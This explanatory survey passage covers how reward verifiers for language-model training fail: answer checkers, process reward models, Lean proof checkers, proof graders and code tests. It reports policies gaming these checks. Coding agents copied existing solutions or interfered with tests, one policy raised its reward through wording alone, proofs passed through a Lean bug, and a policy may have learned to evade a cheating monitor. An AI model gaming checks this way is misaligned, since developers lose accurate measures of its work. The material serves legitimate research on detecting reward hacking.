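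In other experiments, training with RewardAgent's two checks improved both qualities they target, and Chen and colleagues' final factuality reward reduced unsupported claims without lowering overall quality. These results don't cover confidence or sycophancy. So the length experiment is a good reason to measure more than the targeted failure, but it doesn't show that adding a correctness check will usually make something else worse.

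### The argument for rebuilding verifiers

The Qwen team, which develops the Qwen language models, makes a broader argument. A verifier only stands in for what people want, and the team judges how well it does so by three qualities:

- **Scalability:** whether the verifier is cheap enough to score the many responses that training produces.
- **Faithfulness:** how much of what the user wants its verdict reflects.
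- **Robustness:** whether its verdicts stay right on unusual responses and under pressure from a policy that is learning to pass.

According to the team, most current verification methods have only two of three properties: they are easy to run at scale, they capture what the user wants, and they are hard to game. Unit tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but they check only a small part of what the user wants. LLM judges are also easy to run at scale and can consider much more, but a policy learns to exploit them as it gets stronger. Human experts are faithful to what the user wants and hard to fool, but there are too few of them to grade every response.

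A fixed set of verifiers isn't enough partly because people can't fully specify what they want in advance. The shop owner who asked about Dana might not think to forbid advice about reading an employee's messages until a response suggested it. Training then makes the problem worse, because it rewards the policy for exploiting any difference between passing the check and doing what the user wanted. The team therefore expects a cycle in which a new verifier improves the policy until the policy either exploits it or passes so often that the verdicts carry no information. The developer then has to build a better verifier, and the cycle repeats.

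The claim that verifiers lack one of the three qualities describes current methods and has not been proved for all possible ones. The team does cite Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a specified way. This rules out a perfect general checker for code. But the theorem applies equally to code from weak and strong policies, so it gives no reason to expect a particular verifier to get worse as the policy improves.

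Proof checkers are the clearest exception to the cycle. They take little compute, and even a stronger policy can't get an invalid proof past a sound checker. Their weakness is that the formal statement may not express what the person meant. The remedy is to check the statement, since rebuilding the proof checker wouldn't help. The case for rebuilding is stronger for verifiers that rely on a model's judgment, because the policy can learn what that model gets wrong.

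### How well rebuilding works

Mahmoud and colleagues kept each judge fixed throughout training in their rubric experiments, and the results offer evidence on both sides. The share of undeserved credit grew under the weak judge but not under the strong one. So a fixed judge can last for a whole training run if it is much more capable than the policy. The Qwen team's cycle may therefore depend less on the verifier's age than on how much more capable the verifier is than the policy.

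The Qwen team's own coding experiments do not settle whether a fixed set of verifiers is enough. A monitor that the team kept updating during training greatly reduced cheating, but the team compared it with having no monitor, so we don't know how much the updates helped. Revision can also make a verifier worse. When the team wrote more detailed instructions for a model that evaluates code, the model picked the best program less often with the fifth version than with the fourth.

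Rebuilding has its own risks. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. For example, if a language model reviews the policy's responses for new exploits, it will miss any exploit that it mistakes for good work, and the policy will keep earning reward for that exploit in every round. Kohli found that different models tend to make the same errors, which makes this more likely. Rebuilding can also lead the policy to new exploits, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*.

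A developer who rebuilds verifiers therefore needs evidence from outside the loop, such as human labels, program results or searches of reliable sources. The measurements Lamparth and colleagues recommend would also help. By tracking confidence, sycophancy and refusals in the policy's own responses after each round, the developer can spot a bias that has moved to one of them and target it next, before training strengthens it.

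## Checking answers, steps and proofs for reasoning errors

However a developer combines verifiers, each failure needs a check that can detect it. For reasoning errors, the main candidates are answer checkers, process reward models and proof checkers. Suppose a fence is 60 meters long, with a post every 5 meters, including one at each end, and each post costs $4. The 12 gaps need 13 posts, which cost $52. A model answers:

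1. The fence needs 60 / 5 = 12 posts.
2. The posts cost 12 × 4 = 52 dollars.
3. The answer is $52.

The first step leaves out a post, and the second is wrong because 12 × 4 is 48. The mistakes cancel out, so an answer checker accepts the solution. Gupta and Joshi would call this a false positive only if the developer wants the reward to reflect valid reasoning as well as a correct answer.

### What answer checkers accept and reject

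Many reasoning errors change the final answer, and an answer checker catches those with little computation. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a reasoning model's solutions to problems from four mathematics datasets. About 99% or more of the answers that each checker accepted were right. Recall, the share of right answers that a checker accepts, averaged 86% to 93% depending on the checker. On general science questions it was only 35% to 58%.

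The checkers rejected right answers mostly because of how the model had written them. In one case the reference answer was π/4 and the model gave the same angle as 45°. The checkers' recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) looked for the causes of false rejections by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a period at the end, so any rejection was a mistake. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The two lowest figures came from two settings of the same library, math-verify, which disagreed on half of the rewrites. In the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures,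 so much of the problem should be easy to fix. Real responses don't contain these variations in the same proportions, so the percentages are not error rates for ordinary use.

Xin also found a way for wrong answers to pass. One checker tolerates a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. Off-by-one mistakes are common reasoning errors in counting problems, and the first step of the fence solution contains one.

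Rule-based checkers have particular trouble with answers that are formulas, sets or matrices. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) collected 168 cases in which the rule-based checker math-verify and a language model, OpenAI's o3, disagreed about such an answer. Human labels agreed with o3 in 94% of them. The sample leaves out cases in which both were wrong, so it shows which checker to trust when the two disagree but doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy.

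Model-based checkers can be less accurate than rule-based ones. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The two can be combined by applying the rules first and having a model check only the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues did this with a small specialized model and raised recall on the hardest of their four datasets from 0.88 to 0.98, while precision fell by less than a percentage point.

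Developers can avoid most of these problems by asking for a number or a multiple-choice answer, but then the answer reveals less about the reasoning. Aggarwal and colleagues tested models on mathematics and engineering questions whose answers are formulas or similar objects. When the questions listed possible answers, Qwen3-235B got 69.3% right and o3 got 69.1%. Without the lists, the scores fell to 55.6% and 62.9%. Some decline is expected because open questions are harder. But in one example, Qwen3-235B found the right option by working backward from the choices, and an answer checker would give that solution full credit. When the model had to derive the answer itself, it made false assumptions.

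### How process reward models score steps

A process reward model scores every step, so it could catch the mistakes in the fence solution. It is trained on solutions with a label for each step. People can write the labels, as they did for the large public dataset PRM800K, although Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of its labels are wrong. A less laborious method is to have a language model continue the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Labels made this way measure the chance of reaching the right answer, which is not quite the same as whether the step is valid.

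How to combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution depends on what they measure. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied two families of process reward models. They used the last step's score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, because it estimates the chance of success after each step, and the lowest score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, because it is designed to find the first error. Multiplying all the scores is another common choice.

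Suppose the three steps of the fence solution score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9. The whole solution could be scored by its last step (0.9), its lowest step (0.1) or the product of all three (0.027). A model that predicts success would be right to score the last step highly, since $52 is the correct answer, so using only that score would miss the same mistakes that the answer checker missed. The lowest score and the product both expose them, but the product also penalizes long solutions. Twenty sound steps that score 0.95 each have a product of only 0.36.

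### Whether the scores follow wording or logic

A good process reward model should give a solution the same score when only the wording changes, and a much lower score when a change breaks the reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues made both kinds of change to thousands of solutions and measured the average change in the overall score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
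|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Numbers changed in the question but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models passed the wording test, but neither reliably detected errors in logic. When a solution contained an unfounded assumption, the Qwen model lowered many scores by almost a full point but hardly changed many others. The Skywork model mostly did not penalize such assumptions. This may be partly justified, because the Skywork model predicts success, and an assumption that the solution never uses need not affect the answer. The result for unrelated questions is harder to justify, because a calculation of how far someone walks to work shouldn't keep most of its score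 when the question is about the length of a rope.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current process reward models detect fluent text rather than verify reasoning. This conclusion seems too strong for the Qwen model, which reacted sharply to changed numbers. Each model seems to catch some reasoning errors and miss others, and a developer can't assume which errors a given model will catch.

Indifference to wording also did not survive training. The researchers trained a small policy on competition problems with the smaller Skywork model as its only reward. On new problems, the average reward rose from 0.246 to 0.641. When they rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning either, since the policy never solved more than about 4%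 of its training problems. (With the Qwen model as the reward, the policy ended up writing only an empty opening sentence.)

### Letting step scores count only after the answer check

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) proposes a way to use step scores without letting them override the answer checker. The paper starts from a weakness of GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group of responses. If a policy has a 5% chance of solving a problem, there is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that all eight responses in a group will be wrong. Every response then gets the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the problem. In the paper's tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got every response wrong on 45.6% of the prompts in one training set and 82.9% in a harder one.

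VeriGate uses the answer check alone whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all the answers are wrong, it switches to the step scores. Each step gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

Here rⱼ is the score of step j and S is the number of steps. Training reinforces steps whose credit is above the group's average. For example, suppose one wrong solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The steps' credits are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 in the first solution and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the second, with an average of 0.63. Training reinforces the first two steps of the first solution and discourages all the others. Summing does favor early steps in long solutions, because their credit includes more later scores.

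The gate made a large difference. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credits, without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

VeriGate raised the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters from 42.0% to 43.6%. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger, but these are averages of relative improvements. Most of the 12% comes from the model solving three of the 30 problems on AIME, a mathematics competition, instead of two.

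VeriGate addresses the concern that a policy will exploit the step scores well, but it doesn't cover what answer checkers miss. It ignores step scores whenever any answer in the group is right, so the fence solution would still earn full reward. It also relies on the process reward model for the hardest problems, where the scores are least trustworthy. Agrawal and colleagues found that many correct solutions received low scores on the harder training set.

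A scheme for software and command-line tasks comes closer to filling the gap. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent's work into stages, each with a condition that should hold when it ends. A program checks the conditions it can decide, and an LLM judge assesses the rest. A successful attempt earns 1.5 for a stage that meets its condition and 0.5 for one that doesn't. A failed attempt earns −0.8 or −1.2. The stage scores therefore distinguish between successful attempts but never make a failure worth more than a success. They count only when either no attempt in the group succeeds or at least 75% do. A similar rule for mathematics could give the fence solution less reward than a sound one, if the step check detected its mistakes.

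### Proof checkers and the statements they check

A proof checker removes the need to guess whether a step is valid. In Lean, a small core program called the kernel accepts a proof only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems already proved. It would never accept that 12 × 4 = 52. However, someone first has to translate the problem into Lean, and a mistake in the translation can survive a perfect check. Suppose the translator also forgets the last fence post:

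```lean
theorem fence_cost : 60 / 5 * 4 = 48 := by norm_num
```

This theorem is true and the proof is valid, so Lean accepts it, even though the posts cost $52. A faithful translation would state that (60 / 5 + 1) * 4 = 52. The kernel has no access to the original question, so it can't check which version the person meant.

Lean's conventions make some mistakes easy to overlook. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula that looks right can therefore mean something else in Lean.

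*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), the audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, searched for such problems in five widely used sets of Lean theorems. Automatic checks of 13 versions of these benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total, produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of them, the program confirmed a serious defect, such as a theorem with a counterexample or assumptions that contradict each other. Half of the 398 were improper axioms in a single benchmark. The other 4,435 findings are warnings that a person would need to review, and many problems appear in several versions, so the totals do not give an error rate.

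The defects take several forms:

- **Missing parts.** One problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The Lean version left out the second part.
- **Contradictory assumptions.** Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof passed for one combinatorics problem.
- **A wrong source.** One problem swapped two variables in the solution of an equation before anyone translated it.

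A proof of a weaker statement can also look like a breakthrough. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the problem had been mistranslated into a weaker form than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Such defects can raise or lower benchmark scores. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 flawed statements that two AI provers had failed to prove, one prover solved three of them and the other solved two. On another benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered scores.

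Sometimes the error is in the software around the kernel. A bug in older versions of Lean let a command report success without producing a kernel-checked proof. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and a stricter checking program now limits which axioms and commands a proof may use. Training a model on Lean's results rewards it for using any loophole that remains.

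Checking the translation is harder to automate. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known errors in a set of 92 problems, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Newer models may do better, but their verdicts are still judgments rather than proofs. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that automatically translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, well below the 99% that ordinary answer checkers achieve in mathematics, although the system doesn't need a reference answer.

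To verify a proof that is too long for anyone to read, people only need to check the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, and run the proof through a sound proof checker.

Lean can also replace a process reward model when the policy writes formal proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards each command in a proof according to whether Lean can process it, and adds a reward for the whole proof. Fluent wording can't raise a command's score. But a command can be valid without bringing the proof closer to completion, so the reward for the whole proof is still needed.

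### Graders for proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematical proofs are in ordinary language, and translating them into Lean takes a lot of work, so researchers have built language models that grade them as written. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs, had a model write solutions, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scored 0. The grader learned to list a proof's flaws and then score it. Under this scale, a grader should fail the fence solution despite its correct answer.

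Expert labels take a lot of time to produce. The 48 evaluators for *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, spent more than 1,000 hours on grading. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) presents an automatic grader for olympiad problems as a reasonable substitute for human experts in routine use, but still relies on those experts for its main results.

More recent graders do well but still pass many bad proofs. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three inexpensive models a reference proof and the human graders' rubric. On 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems, a majority vote of the models accepted 91.2% of the proofs that human graders had passed. Accepting a proof only when all three models passed it gave the fewest false positives, but human graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs accepted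 this way. In a smaller test, two of the three models agreed with human graders about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at a quarter of the cost or less.

Some of the errors that proof graders make resemble those of process reward models. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader gave too much credit to solutions that followed the structure of the rubric or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. It also treated some fatal errors as minor gaps in justification. It was sometimes too harsh, for instance when it penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof or counted the same flaw twice.

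Grading a proof several times and averaging the scores improves agreement with human graders. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared automatic and human scores on 90 proofs and found a correlation of 0.56 for a single score from one model and 0.73 for the average of five. Adding a model that made different errors raised the correlation to about 0.8. Combining graders works here because their errors differ, whereas Kohli's nine judges mostly made the same ones. The choice of grader still matters, since Gemini 2.5 gave the same proofs higher scores than Gemini 3.1 did, and the human scores were closer to Gemini 3.1's.

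A reference proof can help a grader, but it can also mislead one when a valid proof takes a different route. *QEDBENCH* told its experts to give full credit in such cases. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* groups the reference solutions by approach and writes a separate rubric for each one. *QED-Nano* (2026), which used a grader to provide training rewards, found that adding a reference solution to the marking scheme made the grader slightly less accurate, so it left the solution out. However, it measured accuracy by agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, which can also make mistakes.

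Grading may also get harder as the models that write the solutions improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier working without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong solutions from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, presumably because the strong models' mistakes were more plausible.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asks models to prove false statements. Any claimed proof must contain an error, so the judge only has to decide whether the model claimed to have proved the statement, changed the statement, admitted that it couldn't finish the proof, or pointed out that the statement was false. Three alternative judges each agreed with the original judge on at least 96.9% of responses. The method reliably tests whether a model will invent a proof, but it can't grade proofs of true statements.

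Other researchers try to bring some of Lean's rigor to proofs written in ordinary language. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a method between informal grading and full formal proof, and it located known errors in mathematics papers better than a baseline did. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label the training data for a verifier that checks written proofs step by step. A proof counts as correct if its Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the written steps match it. The training reward depends on both the share of correct steps the verifier accepts and the share of incorrect steps it rejects, so the verifier can't do well by approving everything. Using Lean makes the labels more trustworthy than relying on a model's opinion alone, but they still depend on the reviewing model to detect mismatches between the written steps and the formal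 proof.

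## Finding code bugs with tests and other checks

A verifier can run code as well as read it, which it can't do with a written proof. Running the code helps a lot because models that only read it often misjudge it, as the 2024 reward models that Frick and colleagues tested did. Newer models do better. If Skywork-Reward-V2's 92.8% on RM-Bench is the average of the benchmark's four domains, it scored at least 71% on code, since it can't have scored above 100% on the other three.

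### How tests become a reward

The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* describes one way to build such a reward. The team starts with GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Each one resolves an issue, such as a bug report, and contains a fix and tests for it. An automated pipeline separates the fix from the tests and restores the code to its state before the fix. The policy reads the issue, explores the code and writes its own patch (a set of changes). A program applies the patch and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, so a patch that repairs two of three bugs gets the same reward as an empty one.

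Before the pipeline accepts a task, it confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the human fix. This shows that the tests can tell those two versions apart, but other wrong versions may still pass. The function from the shop owner's request, for example, should return the share of short days on which Dana worked, but it divides by the wrong number. Suppose it came with two tests:

```python
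def share(short_days, dana_days):
    both = [d for d in short_days if d in dana_days]
    return len(both) / len(dana_days)

assert share([3, 9, 14, 20], [3, 9, 14, 21]) == 0.75
assert share([5, 6], [7, 8]) == 0
```

Both tests pass because the two lists in each test have the same length, so it doesn't matter which length the function divides by, although it did matter for the owner's figures. The tests run every line of the function, so a tool that measures coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, would report 100%. Only a test with lists of different lengths would expose the bug.

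Researchers who study automatic bug fixing call a patch that passes its tests "plausible" rather than correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues audited 33 studies relevant to this difference in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (2026). They cite an analysis of two early repair tools in which plausible but wrong patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the tools searched a wider range of patches but stopped at an early one that passed, they found fewer correct patches. Those ratios may not hold for language models, but best-of-n carries a similar risk.

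### Wrong programs that pass

Much of the evidence on weak tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Its tests come from pull requests, like the tests the Qwen team uses in training, so training rewards are likely to have the same weaknesses.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened these tests in two stages. In the first, a language model wrote extra tests. A program found lines that the fix affected but the tests never reached, so the model could add tests for them. In the second, the model made subtly wrong versions of the human fix that still passed, then wrote tests to reject them. Replacing `len(short_days)` with `len(dana_days)` in a correct version of Dana's function would be such a change.

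The researchers then reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The model's first tests exposed wrong patches on 190 tasks. The coverage step, which aimed to reach more lines of code, raised this only to 198, and the deliberately wrong versions raised it to 251.

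One task required code to send a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches passed without converting the password, although they would fail on a numeric one. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

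Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks in which a test required some detail of the human fix, so a different correct patch could fail. They revised those tests before reporting the main results. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, still 15% of the total.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a more cautious method in *Probe to Generate* and found a smaller effect. They also made altered versions of the human fixes, and on 77% of the tasks at least one altered version passed the original tests. They kept a new test only if it accepted the human fix, rejected an altered version, and still worked when they rewrote the fix without changing its behavior. With these tests, the resolved rates of the top ten agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. In one task, an agent had changed the function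 that encoded text for web pages but not the one that decoded it to make links, and the original tests checked only the encoding.

A policy may not find a wrong patch that passes the tests, even if one exists. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but would pass the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. On R2E-Gym, another set of coding tasks, it succeeded on at least 25%.

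Tests for short programs have the same weakness. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, expanding the tests for HumanEval, a set of small Python problems, to 80 times as many lowered models' pass rates by up to 19% to 29%. On a similar set called MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of programs that extended tests rejected, but inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. Counting every newly rejected program as wrong can therefore greatly overstate how often the original tests missed bugs.

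### Right programs that fail

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark, and gave it up less than two years later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

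- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One task came from a pull request that fixed three issues, but described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had a mixture of problems.

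The audited tasks were unusually hard for o3, so the flaw rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But even if all the unaudited tasks were sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, would be flawed.

OpenAI's other reason for abandoning the benchmark was that the answers had appeared in models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some tasks' descriptions or fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description did not state. Contamination and narrow tests make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass tests that would reject an equally good patch from a model that hasn't.

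OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while engineers who reviewed the tasks separately counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. By then the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. They could do this because some broken tasks have tests that are too weak rather than too strict. Weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and 4.1% according to the agents.

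A developer can remove faulty tasks before training. The Qwen team built an agent that explores a task's code, runs commands, and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Against human labels, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91% to 95% for judging the instructions but only 75% to 81% for judging whether the tests matched them. Training on the tasks that passed this filter improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of the benchmark, and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks the policy never solved were more often faulty, so failure on a task may not just mean that it is hard.

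If a model wrote the tests, they would not depend on pull requests, but model-written tests often reject good code. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on 27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong patches. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches on average but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones, so using them as a reward would penalize about half of all good solutions. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected fewer of the wrong patches (74.12%) but accepted more of the correct ones (76.47%).

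The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote tests that judged every patch correctly on 9.21% of tasks. This is a strict standard, since tasks had about 133 patches on average and the researchers had removed the easy tasks. The labels also come from the official tests, which may be too strict. In one case, the official tests required network addresses in a certain order, though the issue didn't specify one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's tests had no such requirement. The researchers also trained a model on good examples of test writing, which roughly tripled the share of tasks on which it judged every patch correctly and made it better at fixing bugs.

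### Passing without solving the task

Even well-matched tests can't show how the policy arrived at its patch. A coding agent can run commands and sometimes use the internet, so it may copy an existing solution or interfere with the tests instead of fixing the bug. The Qwen team first blocked the obvious ways to do this, for instance by cutting off internet access where a task didn't require it. After that, attempts in which the agent tampered with the tests passed less often than average. But agents still retrieved an existing solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those attempts passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts.

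The team therefore added a monitor that reads the full record of an attempt, including the commands, the files opened and the network access. If the record matches a known pattern of illegitimate behavior, training reduces the reward. On average across three benchmarks, illegitimate solutions that passed the tests fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%, and legitimate ones rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team credits these results to the monitor and the task filter together, but the detailed comparison is between training with and without the monitor. Its results for each benchmark show an effect that the averages hide:

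| Benchmark | Passed legitimately, without → with monitor | Passed illegitimately | Passed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |

The total pass rate fell on every benchmark, so a developer who relied on the tests alone would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. The tests alone would also have misled the developer during training without the monitor, where the pass rate stayed high late in the run while the share of legitimate solutions fell sharply.

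However, the monitor that reduced the rewards also produced these measurements. An attempt counts as legitimate if the monitor does not flag it, so the real rate of illegitimate solutions could be higher than 0.56%. Part of the improvement may also come from the policy learning to avoid what the monitor detects. An independent review of a sample of attempts would help settle this.

### Working code that a maintainer would reject

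Code can pass good tests without cheating and still be unacceptable to its maintainers. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore adjusted the models' scores for strict or inconsistent reviewing, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would get an adjusted score of 50%.

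After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would still not have been accepted. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others had ordinary bugs that the tests had missed, and either broke other code or didn't fix the issue. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to the reviewers as a human contributor would. METR expects better prompting could fix many of the problems.

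Tests don't penalize needless rewriting, which reviewers dislike. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) plants small bugs in working programs and asks models to fix them with as few changes as possible. Its precision score is roughly the share of changed lines that were necessary. If a bug needs one changed line and the model changes 20, precision is about 5%. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of programs with a precision of 39.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 75.7% with a precision of 71.8%. A reward based on tests would score the two models almost equally, although GPT-5.1-Codex leaves much more unnecessary change for a person to review. Letting an agent run the tests and try again raised pass rates but not precision.

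Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, created the benchmark FrontierCode, which combines several checks to cover more of what maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the original version, in which maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and decided what a patch must do to be acceptable.

| What the benchmark checks | How it checks |
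|---|---|
| The patch does what the task asks | Runs tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to the names and wording in the patch |
| The project still builds, and its other checks pass | Runs the project's own commands and looks for errors |
| The policy's own tests are meaningful | Runs them on the original code, where they should fail |
| The patch changes no more than it should | Limits the files and number of lines, sometimes with a language model's review |
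| The code is readable and follows conventions | A language model reviews it against a written criterion |

Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before accepting the change. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted average over all the criteria. This rule prevents good style from making up for a bug, which RewardAgent's sum would allow.

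One task asked for a new function that prints warnings, and for every warning in the program to use it. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function only for the first line and printed the rest directly. If someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. Because the current output was correct, a test of it could not have found this problem. The maintainer had required correct use of the function for a patch to pass, so this one failed.

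Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers, and it puts more weight on thoroughness. For instance, if the task describes a bug and similar code nearby has the same bug, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score in October, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

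A patch can pass every blocker and still lose points for style, so these scores are not the share of patches that a maintainer would accept, and Opus 5.5 must have passed all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts. Blockers also include correctness, so a low score can come from ordinary bugs. Comparing 45.5% with the 80.3% that models reached on SWE-bench Pro would therefore exaggerate the gap between passing tests and acceptable work, especially as the tasks differ. METR's study measures that gap more directly because its reviewers judged patches that had already passed the tests, though its models are older.

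### Security flaws and properties that must always hold

Tests check code on particular inputs, usually ones an honest user might enter, so they can miss the untested inputs an attacker looks for. For example, a website that copies whatever a visitor types straight into a database command may pass every ordinary test, but a visitor who types part of a command could read or delete the data.

A static analyzer can catch this without running the program. It traces how data moves through the code and warns if text from a visitor can reach the database unchecked. Security scanners apply many such rules and also check for software components with known flaws. A developer could use a scanner as a reward by subtracting points for each new warning. An empty program produces no warnings, though, so the scan should count only for patches that pass the tests. Scanners also tend to miss flaws that depend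 on the program's purpose. For example, they have no general rule that one customer must not see another's orders, because some sites allow everyone to see everything.

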